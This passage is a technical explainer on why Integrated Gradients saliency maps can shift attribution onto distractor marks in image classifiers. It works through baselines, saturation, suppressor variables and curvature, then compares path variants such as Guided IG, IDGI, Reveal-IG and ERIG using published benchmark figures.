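The network is the same in all nine cells. In every column, the white pixel's attribution is 0.3 higher than the black pixel's, which is also how much the score rises when the pixel goes from black to white. The choice of baseline therefore changes the attribution of each colour but not the difference between two colours, which comes from the network.

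*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but IG with a baseline of zeros gives that reading no attribution, however strongly it affects the model's output.

The map can also change when only the number code for the colours changes. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. To cancel the shift $m$ in the pixel values, they replaced each first-layer neuron's bias $b$ (a constant added to its weighted sum) with $b - w \cdot m$, where $w$ is the neuron's weights. The two networks then gave the same output for every digit. Their IG maps differed with a baseline of zeros, which is black in one code and white in the other, but matched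 when the baseline was black in both.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues next added the same pattern of checkered boxes to every image and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. The boxes appeared in the IG maps with either baseline, and they consider this attribution misleading. But the adjusted network does depend on the boxes, because without them the biases would still apply the correction, which could change the score. The boxes show up because they are in the image and not in the baseline. Adding them to the baseline would restore the original map.

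There are three ways to check for this cause:

- Recompute both maps with a different baseline. This leaves the photographs alone, but it changes the multiplier for every pixel and the whole path, so attributions outside the mark will move too.
- Invert the mark's colours and keep the baseline. The network now receives a different picture, so the experimenter has to check the score again. Clark and colleagues avoided this by reversing the number code instead and retraining, which turned the watermark's gain into a loss in two of their three groups of networks.
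- Save the average gradients before multiplying them by the distance. If they are no larger on the mark than on ordinary background, the mark's distance from the baseline accounts for its extra attribution.

The last check is the cheapest, because the program computes those averages anyway.

*TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) measures the Euclidean distance between two IG maps of the same image, one with a baseline of zeros and one with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. Across five network designs and three datasets of small images, this distance ranged from 0.42 to 10.95. The distances are hard to compare between networks because networks with larger logits have larger attributions, which tend to increase the distance. Dividing by the size of the zero-baseline map would remove most of that problem.

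### Credit shared with the object

IG can also move credit to a mark because the mark and the object are both evidence for the same class. The first section's example, $\min(1, a + d)$, shows this if $a$ is the object and $d$ is the mark. IG gives the object the whole score of 1 when it is alone, but gives each input ½ when both are present. Adding the mark therefore halves the object's attribution, although neither the score nor the object has changed.

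A fainter mark draws less attribution away from the object. For a mark of brightness $d$, the object's share of the attribution is $1/(1+d)$ and the mark's share is $d/(1+d)$, so a mark at a quarter of full brightness receives 0.2. Several marks together draw away more, and with four marks of this kind at full brightness, the object's share would be only 0.2.

The equal split is a convention. If the object brightened fully before the mark began to appear, the object would get 1 and the mark 0, and the attributions would still add up to the score. The reverse order would give the object 0 and the mark 1. IG rules out both results because its straight path treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several paths can also treat them alike, and here averaging the two one-at-a-time orders again gives each input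 ½. The object therefore loses attribution because IG treats the two inputs alike, and more integration steps will not change that.

To find out whether there is credit to share, remove each part alone and then both. This takes four scores, and combining them gives a measure of overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = F(\text{object}) + F(\text{mark}) - F(\text{both}) - F(\text{neither})$$

For $\min(1, a + d)$ the overlap is $1 + 1 - 1 - 0 = 1$, and for any weighted sum it is 0. Suppose a clean dog photograph has a dog logit of 8.0 and the marked one has 8.1. With the dog removed and the hole filled, the logit is 3.0 with the mark and 1.0 without it. The overlap is $8.0 + 3.0 - 8.1 - 1.0 = 1.9$. The mark adds 2.0 to the logit on its own but only 0.1 beside the dog, so it repeats evidence that the dog already provides.

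Filling the hole left by the dog distorts the result less here than in an ordinary removal test. Both pictures without the dog contain the filling, and their logits enter the formula with opposite signs, so any amount the filling adds equally to both cancels. The filling can still distort the result if its effect on the logit depends on whether the mark is present.

A large overlap shows that the two parts duplicate each other. It doesn't show how IG divided the credit between them, because that depends on the scores of all the dimmed images in between. If the overlap is larger than the effect of the mark alone, the mark lowers the score in the complete picture, as the red marker did in some cat pictures.

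### Steep gradients where the score is flat

Steep gradients on the saturated stretch of the path can give single pixels a lot of attribution. Suppose the score reaches 1 at 30 percent brightness and stays there. Over the remaining 70 percent, one white pixel has a gradient of +2 and another has −2. Their effects on the score cancel at every step, but this stretch adds $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ to the first pixel's attribution and −1.4 to the second's. Each amount is larger in magnitude than the entire score. If both pixels are in the mark, its signed sum is unaffected and only its absolute share grows. If the first is in the mark and the second is in the background, the mark's signed sum also rises by 1.4.

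Kapishnikov and colleagues found conditions like these in a trained network. They compared the length of the full gradient with the length of the part that points along the path, which is the only part that changes the score. The full gradient was an order of magnitude longer. That alone isn't surprising, because an image has so many pixel values that nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the path. If the sideways parts of the gradient pointed in unrelated directions from one step to the next, averaging over 200 steps would shrink them to about 7 percent of their size.

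For a photograph of a house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at 10, 50 and 90 percent of the path with those at all other steps. The gradients tended to be correlated, so they accumulated on pixels away from the bird. The published comparison covers only one photograph, so it shows that the mechanism occurs but not how often.

Kapishnikov and colleagues call the resulting attribution "noise" and change the integration path to avoid it, using a method described in the next section. The term fits if the map is meant to show which regions produced the score. But the gradients are real, and a small change to just one of the pixels that receive this attribution would change the score.

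Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much attribution comes from the flat stretch, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They found the first point on the path at which the logit had covered 90 percent of the distance from its baseline value to its final value. They then computed IG separately for the parts of the path before and after it. By completeness, the signed total for the late part is one ninth of that for the early part. The absolute totals were very different:

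| Network | Position of the 90% point on the path | Late attribution divided by early | Same ratio with a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In Inception-v3, the part of the path that supplied a tenth of the rise in the score accounted for about 70 percent of the absolute attribution, in large part because it covered 72 percent of the path. In two of the three networks, even the part that supplied the last hundredth of the rise accounted for more absolute attribution than everything before it.

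The early and late maps also had little in common. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for Inception-v3 and 0.47 for VGG-19. The full map resembled the late map more than the early one in all three networks. An ordinary IG map therefore shows mostly gradients from images that the network had already recognised.

Miglani and colleagues conclude that the early map is more faithful. They removed pixels in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the early map, 0.16 for the late map and 0.25 for the full one. They replaced the removed pixels with flat grey, and such fillings cause problems, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.25 is weak evidence. The low value for the late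 map is more convincing, and the same ordering held for the other two networks.

The check needs only two plots, which show the score and the length of the gradient at each step of the path. If the score levels off while the gradient stays long, the next step is to split the integral where the score levels off and sum the mark's signed attributions over each part. For example, the mark might total +1.2, with +0.1 from the early part and +1.1 from the late part, while the score rises by only 0.2 in the late part. Almost all of the mark's attribution would then come from the late part, where negative attributions from other pixels offset most of it.

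Plotting the score should come before splitting the path, because the late part may not be saturated. If the score climbs to 10 and then falls back to 8, the late part includes a real decline. The split point will also differ between the clean and marked photographs if it is chosen separately for each, so it is best to use the same one for both.

The choice of score affects this cause too. The gradient of a class probability $p$ contains the gradient of that class's logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Explaining the probability therefore shrinks late gradients when the network is very confident, but many of them remain when the final probability is moderate.

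### Suppression

A mark can also gain attribution as a suppressor, which the network uses to remove noise from other pixels. In the two-input example from the first section, $x_1 = s + n$ combines the signal $s$ that the network should report with unrelated noise $n$, and $x_2 = n$ is the noise alone. A linear model computes

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,n$$

The result equals $s$ for any noise only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -1$. The best model therefore has to weight the uninformative input as heavily as the informative one.

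In their work on signals and distractors, Kindermans and colleagues show that the noise also determines the ratio of the weights. If the second input contained the noise at double strength, its weight would be −½. Doubling the signal instead would halve both weights and leave their ratio unchanged. The noise terms in the two IG attributions cancel in the total, but both remain in the map.

A distractor can get a large weight even when the cancellation is imperfect. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed an example with two measurement channels and two classes. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second had only 0.04. The best linear classifier reached 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its IG attributions would be less lopsided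 than its weights, because IG multiplies each weight by the channel's value, and the second channel's values were much smaller.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general two-input case. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's weight is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor therefore gets a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated, and IG and most of the other methods they studied then give it credit.

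Networks aren't linear, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example where the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + n$, $x_2 = s_2 - n$ and $x_3 = n$, and the best score is

$$f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

They show that plain gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) all attribute part of the score to $x_3$. IG does too. With $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are 5, −1 and 2, and the score is 3. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 2.5, −1.5 and 2 to these inputs. If the two signals swap values, the score is still 3, but the attribution of $x_3$ becomes −2. So in a non-linear model, the attribution of the same noise can change sign when the signals around it change.

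It is harder to establish whether image networks do much of this. For every neuron in VGG16, Kindermans and colleagues compared the neuron's weights with a direction learned from how its inputs vary with its output. The learned direction captured more of the information in the input. They take this to mean that the weights largely serve to cancel noise. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't identify any particular region as a suppressor.

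#### Is credit to a suppressor an error?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that giving importance to a suppressor is an error for most purposes. It proposes that attribution methods should satisfy a "statistical association property", which allows an input non-zero importance only if it is statistically related to the class. People use maps to find shortcuts, make discoveries or decide what to change in the world, and highlighting a suppressor misleads them for all of these purposes. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on it.

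The opposing view is that IG describes the function the network computes, and that function depends on $x_2$. For example, the model $x_1 - x_2$ outputs 0.6 at a baseline of (0.6, 0) and 0.5 at an input of (0.6, 0.1), and only $x_2$ differs between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues require $x_2$ to get non-zero attribution in such a case, and completeness fixes it at −0.1. The statistical association property requires zero. No method can satisfy both requirements here, so a better formula can't settle the dispute.

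Removal tests can't settle the question either. Haufe and colleagues point out that deleting a suppressor makes the model perform worse, so a test that removes inputs and measures the drop in performance will rate attribution to the suppressor as faithful. In the three-input example, setting $x_3$ to zero changes the score from 3 to −5 and reverses the predicted class.

Their deeper objection is to the idea that a model "uses" such an input at all. If the noise changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both change and the output, $x_1 - x_2$, stays the same. The output changes only when someone edits $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, which may never happen outside an experiment. Still, they accept that a developer deciding which inputs to drop needs to know about $x_2$, and that crediting it is correct for that purpose.

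The statistical association property, which Haufe and colleagues define for one input at a time, also has a problem in the three-input example. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone is related to the class, because the class depends on the signs of both signals together. None of the three inputs would therefore count as important, although together they determine the class completely. A workable version would have to consider groups of inputs while still excluding the suppressor.

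For a distractor test, it seems most sensible to treat attribution to a suppressor as an accurate reflection of how the network works, but not as evidence of a shortcut. Counting how often the mark occurs with each class in the training data can show whether it is informative. To test whether the network uses the mark to cancel noise, one can vary it in two ways. With a watermark that lies partly over a dog, the first is to change the opacity of the whole watermark, and the second is to change only the part beside the dog. If the score stays steady in the first case and moves in the second, the network is probably using one part of the watermark to correct for the other.

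Suppression is an unlikely explanation if the sticker doesn't touch the object and the training images contained no stickers, because the network can't have learned to cancel stickers specifically. It may, however, have learned to cancel uneven lighting or objects that cover part of the scene, which Haufe and colleagues list as likely suppressors in photographs, and a sticker could trigger the same response.

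### A sharply curved score surface

Images that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. A short step along the surface leaves the gradient pointing almost the same way where the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a long way where the surface bends sharply. For example, moving 0.01 along the edge of a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, while the same step on a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees.

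Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two images with the same score, then under certain smoothness conditions

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the images measured along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature in the area, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The parameter $\beta$ comes from softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a smooth version of the ReLU. The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply softplus bends and the closer it is to the ReLU. The gradient may turn less than the bound allows.

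The theorem covers plain gradients rather than IG, which averages gradients over the path. Averaging can remove the effect of curvature. In the score $a + 0.1\sin(100\,d)$, the gradient for $d$ swings between +10 and −10, but with a zero baseline the IG attribution for $d$ stays between −0.1 and +0.1. This may partly explain why IG was the hardest method to disrupt in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues.

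It doesn't protect IG when the ripple depends on the difference between two pixels, as in

$$f(a, d) = a + 0.1 \sin\big(100\,(a - d)\big)$$

When $a$ and $d$ are both 1, they stay equal along the whole path from black. The gradients are therefore 11 and −10 throughout, and IG gives 11 to $a$ and −10 to $d$. Lowering $d$ by 0.0314, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, leaves the score at exactly 1. But the ripple's gradients now change sign along the path and average to zero, so IG gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $d$. A change too faint to notice has reduced the total absolute attribution from 21 to 1.

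The evidence that trained networks behave like this comes mainly from attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues made IG maps on VGG-16 match chosen targets, and report comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. More recently, Mahato and colleagues show an example in which an attack moved the attribution in an IG map for a handwritten 7 while the predicted digit remained correct. That is one example on a small network, but the optimised perturbations that Myana and colleagues tested in 2026 also changed IG maps on larger networks. An ordinary sticker is a large, unoptimised change, so curvature is less likely to explain a shift it causes than one caused by a faint watermark or compression noise.

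One check is to replace every ReLU with softplus and recompute both maps. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well and that smoothing recovered the original maps after an attack. If smoothing removes the attribution on the mark, sharp bends in the surface probably caused it. But the smoothed network is a different function, and its attributions add up to its own score, so the experimenter should confirm that it still gives both photographs the same class.

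Another check leaves the network unchanged and averages the maps from 10 to 50 copies of the marked photograph, each with faint random noise added. The spread between the maps also shows how much the mark's attribution varies when only the noise changes.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start by checking for problems that could invalidate later results, and to leave the checks that need new images or training data until last.

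1. Confirm that the number of integration steps is sufficient, then repeat the test with faint noise. If the noise moves the mark's signed sum by as much as the shift under study, use smoothed or averaged maps from here on.
2. Compare the average gradients on the mark with those on the background, then change the baseline. If the gradients are ordinary and the mark's gain disappears with a baseline of its own colour, distance is a sufficient explanation.
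3. Plot the score and the gradient length along the path, and split the mark's sum at the point where the score levels off. Repeat this for any new baseline, since each baseline has its own path.
4. Score the four pictures with the object, the mark, both and neither. A gain that arises early on the path, together with a large overlap, points to shared credit.
5. Test for suppression if the mark overlaps the object, or if the training pictures contained similar marks. This comes last because it requires varying parts of the mark separately, and because the first four checks can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

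## Changing the baseline or the path

An IG map depends on the choice of a baseline and a path from it to the photograph. Changing the baseline can stop a mark from gaining attribution merely because of its colour, and changing the path can avoid images where the score barely changes but the gradients are large. Neither change alters the network, so a mark that the network responds to should still show up in the map.

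### Baselines other than black

A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. The simplest fix is to compute IG from black and again from white, then average the two maps. For the linear pixel with a weight of 0.3 in the previous section, the average is 0.15 if the pixel is white, 0 if it is mid-grey and −0.15 if it is black. A mid-grey baseline gives the same values, so averaging moves the blind spot from black to grey. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.15 in all three cases, which removes the blind spot but loses the signs and completeness.

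In a deep network the gradients differ between the two paths, so the attributions of grey pixels cancel only partially. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how the baseline affects object localisation. Their score is the chance that a random pixel in the region people annotated as the object has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so random attributions would score 0.5. On ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.667 with both black and white baselines. On retina photographs, adding the white baseline lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.824.

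With a random-noise baseline, no single colour is always invisible in the map, but a single noise image adds its own speckle. Averaging the maps from many noise images removes the speckle. If the noise is uniform between black and white, averaging also makes mid-grey pixels invisible again, at least for a linear score. With two random baselines, the IG localisation score rose to 0.689 on ImageNet and fell to 0.791 on the retina photographs.

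Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline means comparing each pixel with its surroundings instead of with a fixed colour. A black sticker on a white wall gets a large multiplier (the difference between the pixel and the baseline), but the inside of a large flat area gets a small one because blurring hardly changes it. For example, blurring a white 28 by 28 pixel square on black with a standard deviation of 10 pixels leaves its centre at 70 percent of full brightness and its corners at about 25 percent. The multiplier is 0.3 at the centre and 0.75 at the corners, so the map would favour the outline of a sticker this size even if the gradients were equal.

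Blurred baselines also complicate a distractor test, because the marked and clean photographs no longer share a baseline. If $\tilde{x}'$ and $x'$ are their blurred copies, the total attribution changes by

$$\big[F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)\big] - \big[F(\tilde{x}') - F(x')\big]$$

If the baseline is a blurred copy of each photograph, adding a mark to the photograph also changes the baseline. The total attribution can therefore change even if the network gives the clean and marked photographs the same score. Using the blurred clean photograph as the baseline for both avoids this, but the mark then differs from the baseline by its full contrast.

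Expected gradients uses real photographs as baselines and averages the attributions over them. Each gradient can come from a different photograph and a different point on the path, so the method need not take more computation than ordinary IG. For a linear score, the result is the same as using the average photograph as the baseline, so a pixel that matches the average photograph at its position receives zero attribution.

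It matters whether the baseline photographs contain the distractor. Suppose half of them have a watermark in the same place, as in the balanced training set of Clark and colleagues. With a linear score, pixels in the watermark's area that would have average brightness without it get attributions of equal size and opposite sign in marked and unmarked pictures. In a map of absolute values, that area would be equally bright whether or not the watermark was there.

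Expected gradients can also highlight other objects in the scene. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) show it highlighting a dog in a picture labelled "basketball" and a musician in a picture labelled "sax". They call these objects irrelevant to the label, although a musician may well be evidence for a saxophone.

The measured benefit of real-image baselines is inconsistent. In Zhuo and Ge's test on ImageNet with Inception-v3, these baselines raised the localisation score from 0.536 to 0.666. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found no such gain on a ResNet-50, where the share of positive attribution on the object was 0.505 with expected gradients and 0.518 with plain IG. The difference may be partly because Zhuo and Ge took their baselines from other classes, while Murphy and Shrestha drew theirs from 100 random training photographs.

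When the distractor is a mark inserted into a photograph, the clean photograph can also serve as the baseline. Only the mark's pixels differ between the two images, so they receive all the attribution, which by completeness sums to the change in the score. If the dog logit is 8.0 without the mark and 7.7 with it, the mark's attributions sum to −0.3. This map can show which parts of the mark raised or lowered the score, but not what made the network answer "dog".

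The opposite approach is to paste the mark onto the black baseline. The mark then gets zero attribution even if the network relies on it, so this approach would hide a shortcut.

### Guided IG

Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, is aimed at steep gradients on the flat part of the path. It lets the network's gradients decide the order in which the pixel values change:

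1. Start from the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel value.
2. Among the values that have not yet reached their level in the photograph, pick the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those values towards the photograph, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
4. Recompute the gradients and repeat until every value matches the photograph.

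A pixel value that changes while its gradient is small receives little attribution. In an example with a flower pot, Guided IG makes the less important pixels appear first, and its map has less attribution outside the pot than the IG map. Completeness still holds, because it holds for any path between the same two images. But Guided IG, like IG, gives no attribution to a pixel whose colour already matches the baseline, because that pixel never changes along the path.

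Guided IG can also give a redundant mark more credit than IG does. Suppose the score is $\min(1, a + 0.5d)$, where $a$ is the object and $d$ the mark, both 1 in the photograph. The mark is redundant because removing it leaves the score at 1. On the straight path, the score reaches 1 when both inputs are at 2/3, so IG gives the object 2/3 and the mark 1/3. Guided IG moves the mark all the way to 1 first because the mark has the smaller gradient. The mark therefore gets its full 0.5, and the object gets the remaining 0.5.

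Guided IG's path can stray far from the straight line and pass through images unlike any the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With $K$ anchors, Guided IG runs separately on $K + 1$ segments and adds up the results. More anchors make the map more like an ordinary IG map.

These are the 2021 localisation scores with a black baseline. The edge detector involves no network.

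| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG was clearly better than IG on ImageNet but did worse than the edge detector on the retina photographs. The retina sample had only 165 images, but a drop from 0.833 to 0.619 is large. With twenty anchors, the default Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest, Guided IG scored better than IG on both datasets.

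Kapishnikov and colleagues also uncovered the highest-ranked regions of each photograph and recorded how quickly the class probability recovered. With black and white baselines on the ImageNet Inception network, IG scored 0.499, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.516, and Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546.

The Guided IG paper also includes a test that needs no annotation. The test follows a path from an image through two random points and back to the start. The paper argues that each pixel's attribution should be zero for such a loop, because each loop cancels against its reverse when averaged over all possible loops. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of Guided IG was between a third and a fifth of IG's, depending on the network. This supports the claim that Guided IG accumulates less noise, although a method with smaller attributions overall would also have a smaller squared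 error.

These tests show that the maps concentrate more on annotated objects and on regions that restore the prediction. None of the tests used an injected distractor, such as a sticker, so they don't show that less attribution moves to one.

### Blur IG, IDGI and IG²

Blur IG starts its path at a completely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, rather than fading it in, so the user doesn't have to pick a baseline colour. A small sticker appears only late in the path, while a large one is present for most of it. In the 2021 comparison, Blur IG's localisation score was 0.662 on ImageNet, just above plain IG, and 0.830 on the retina photographs. Murphy and Shrestha got better results with a maximum blur of 10 than with the software's default of 50.

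Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep whatever path the user chooses and change how each step distributes credit. They divide a step into a part along the gradient, which changes the score, and a sideways part, which doesn't. IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration) discards the sideways part. If the score changes by $\Delta F$ in a step and the gradient for pixel value $i$ is $g_i$, that value receives

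$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\Delta F$$

When the score is flat, $\Delta F$ is zero and no pixel receives attribution, however steep the gradients are. This removes the saturation problem. The formula also doesn't multiply by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel can receive attribution even when the baseline is black.

The four-input example from the section on measuring the shift shows the drawback of IDGI. The score is $0.4a_1 + 0.4a_2 + 0.5d_1 - 0.5d_2$, and inserting the distractor leaves it at 0.8. IDGI gives each object pixel 0.16 and each distractor pixel 0.24. The distractor pixels therefore get 61 percent of the attribution, all of it positive, even though $d_2$ lowers the score. IDGI gives exactly the same map for the clean photograph, in which both distractor pixels are black. A test that only compared the two maps would therefore find no shift, and IDGI would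 appear to have solved the problem.

Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on 11 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and reported large improvements. The independent IDGI results below come from insertion, deletion and localisation tests on ordinary photographs.

IG² changes both the baseline and the path. It takes a reference picture from another class and alters the photograph step by step so that the activations in one of the network's last layers become more like those for the reference. The final picture becomes the baseline, and the sequence of pictures, in reverse, becomes the path. At each step, IG² multiplies the gradient of the score by the gradient of the distance to the reference, so a pixel receives little credit if either gradient is small.

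This approach is meant to address the colour blind spot and saturation. Zhuo and Ge report an ImageNet localisation score of 0.805 for IG², compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG. IG scored 0.655 in the 2021 study, which used a different version of Inception and different images, so scores are comparable only within a study. IG² also performed best when Zhuo and Ge restored the highest-ranked pixels first, and performed about as well as expected gradients when they deleted those pixels first.

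The test images included some with distractors, though these were part of the original scenes. On these images, baselines from classes close to the network's top prediction gave a localisation score of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for baselines from random other classes. On images with a plain background, the random-class baselines scored higher, at 0.781 compared with 0.755. Choosing the better kind of baseline therefore requires knowing beforehand whether the image contains a distractor, which is often what the saliency map is supposed to reveal.

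IG² also gives each photograph its own baseline, which creates the same problem for a before-and-after comparison as a blurred baseline does. Averaging over about ten references, as Zhuo and Ge recommend, takes 10 to 20 times as long as IG.

### Reveal-IG

Reveal-IG (Murphy and Shrestha, June 2026) averages the network's score over many noisy images at each point on the path, so an odd response to any one dimmed image has less influence on the map.

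At each point, every pixel value has a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. At the start, the mean is the average colour of the dataset and the spread is as wide as the usual variation between photographs. Along the path, the mean moves to the pixel's actual value and the spread shrinks, so the photograph gradually emerges from noise. If $G$ is the average score over images drawn from these curves, the attribution of pixel value $i$ is the sum of two integrals along the path:

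$$\int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\, d\mu_i \;+\; \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\, d\sigma_i$$

The first term is close to ordinary IG. The second credits the reduction in uncertainty about the pixel, so even a pixel of average colour can get some attribution. For a linear score, the second term is zero, and a pixel of average colour still gets no attribution.

Murphy and Shrestha use a function of two inputs to illustrate the problem they want to solve. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle, always far from the input being explained. The IG attributions changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight path from the baseline to that input. The Reveal-IG attributions changed too, but less.

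They then tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a pretrained ResNet-50. The first two columns below compare restoring the highest-ranked pixels with removing them. The first column ranks pixels by absolute attribution, and the second by positive attribution only. The third column is the share of positive attribution that falls on the object, for the 879 photographs with suitable outlines. For the last column, they removed random sets of pixels and correlated each set's total attribution with the change in the logit. Higher is better in every column.

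| Method | Insertion minus deletion, absolute | Insertion minus deletion, positive | Share on object | Correlation with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Expected gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

Guided IG beats plain IG in all four columns of the table, as it did on a vision transformer, and ranks second to Reveal-IG in every column except the first. Reveal-IG has the clearest lead when the sign of the attribution matters. This is encouraging for distractor tests because a mark can raise or lower the score.

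However, the best correlation in the table's last column is only 0.08, so the attributions predicted almost none of the variation in what happened when random pixels were removed. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing a sticker still needs to remove it and run the model again.

Much of the improvement comes from noise that remains at the end of the path. In the main results, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the network's rescaled units, or about 14 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the standard deviation to 1/256, the score in the second column fell from 0.234 to 0.124. That is still above IG's 0.076, but the drop suggests that the final smoothing accounts for more of the gain than the new path does.

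The remaining noise also means that the map's attributions add up to the change in the average score over noisy images, not to the score of the photograph. In a distractor test, the experimenter should therefore check that both this average and the ordinary score stay nearly the same when the mark is added. A Reveal-IG map took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG. The image tests didn't include injected distractors.

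### Entropy-regularised IG

Entropy-regularised IG (ERIG), which Myana and colleagues published in November 2026, is closely related to IDGI. It also divides up the change in score at each step, but with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit is spread. At a low temperature, a few pixels with steep gradients receive almost all of it. At a very high temperature, every pixel receives the same share, so the map is perfectly smooth but doesn't show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues chose $\tau = 3$ by experiment. A small change in the image can alter the map partly by changing the weights, and they prove that this part of the effect has an upper bound that shrinks as $\tau$ grows.

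The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. But no weight is ever zero, and ERIG therefore loses a useful guarantee of IG. Adding a fifth pixel that the network ignores to the four-input example gives these attributions at $\tau = 3$:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Ignored pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| ERIG | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

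The gradients here are small compared with the temperature, so the credit is spread almost evenly. In a large image, an ignored pixel's weight can't exceed one divided by the number of pixel values. If the score rises all along the path, an ignored region's share of the attribution therefore can't exceed its share of the area. That share is modest, but a non-zero ERIG attribution no longer proves that the network depends on a pixel.

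Myana and colleagues compared the methods on several pretrained networks, and their results for ResNet101 are the closest to Murphy and Shrestha's. Overlap is the area shared by the thresholded map and the object divided by their combined area, averaged over many thresholds. Instability is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, for the worst of 50 random perturbations.

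| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 88.4 |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.064 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

ERIG scores about the same as IDGI on insertion and deletion, and much better on the other two measures. Its map is about 8,000 times as stable as IG's when stability isn't adjusted for the size of the attributions. The adjusted figure in the table, about 28 times, is fairer because ERIG has no large positive and negative attributions that cancel. Even so, a method that spreads credit evenly can easily produce a stable map.

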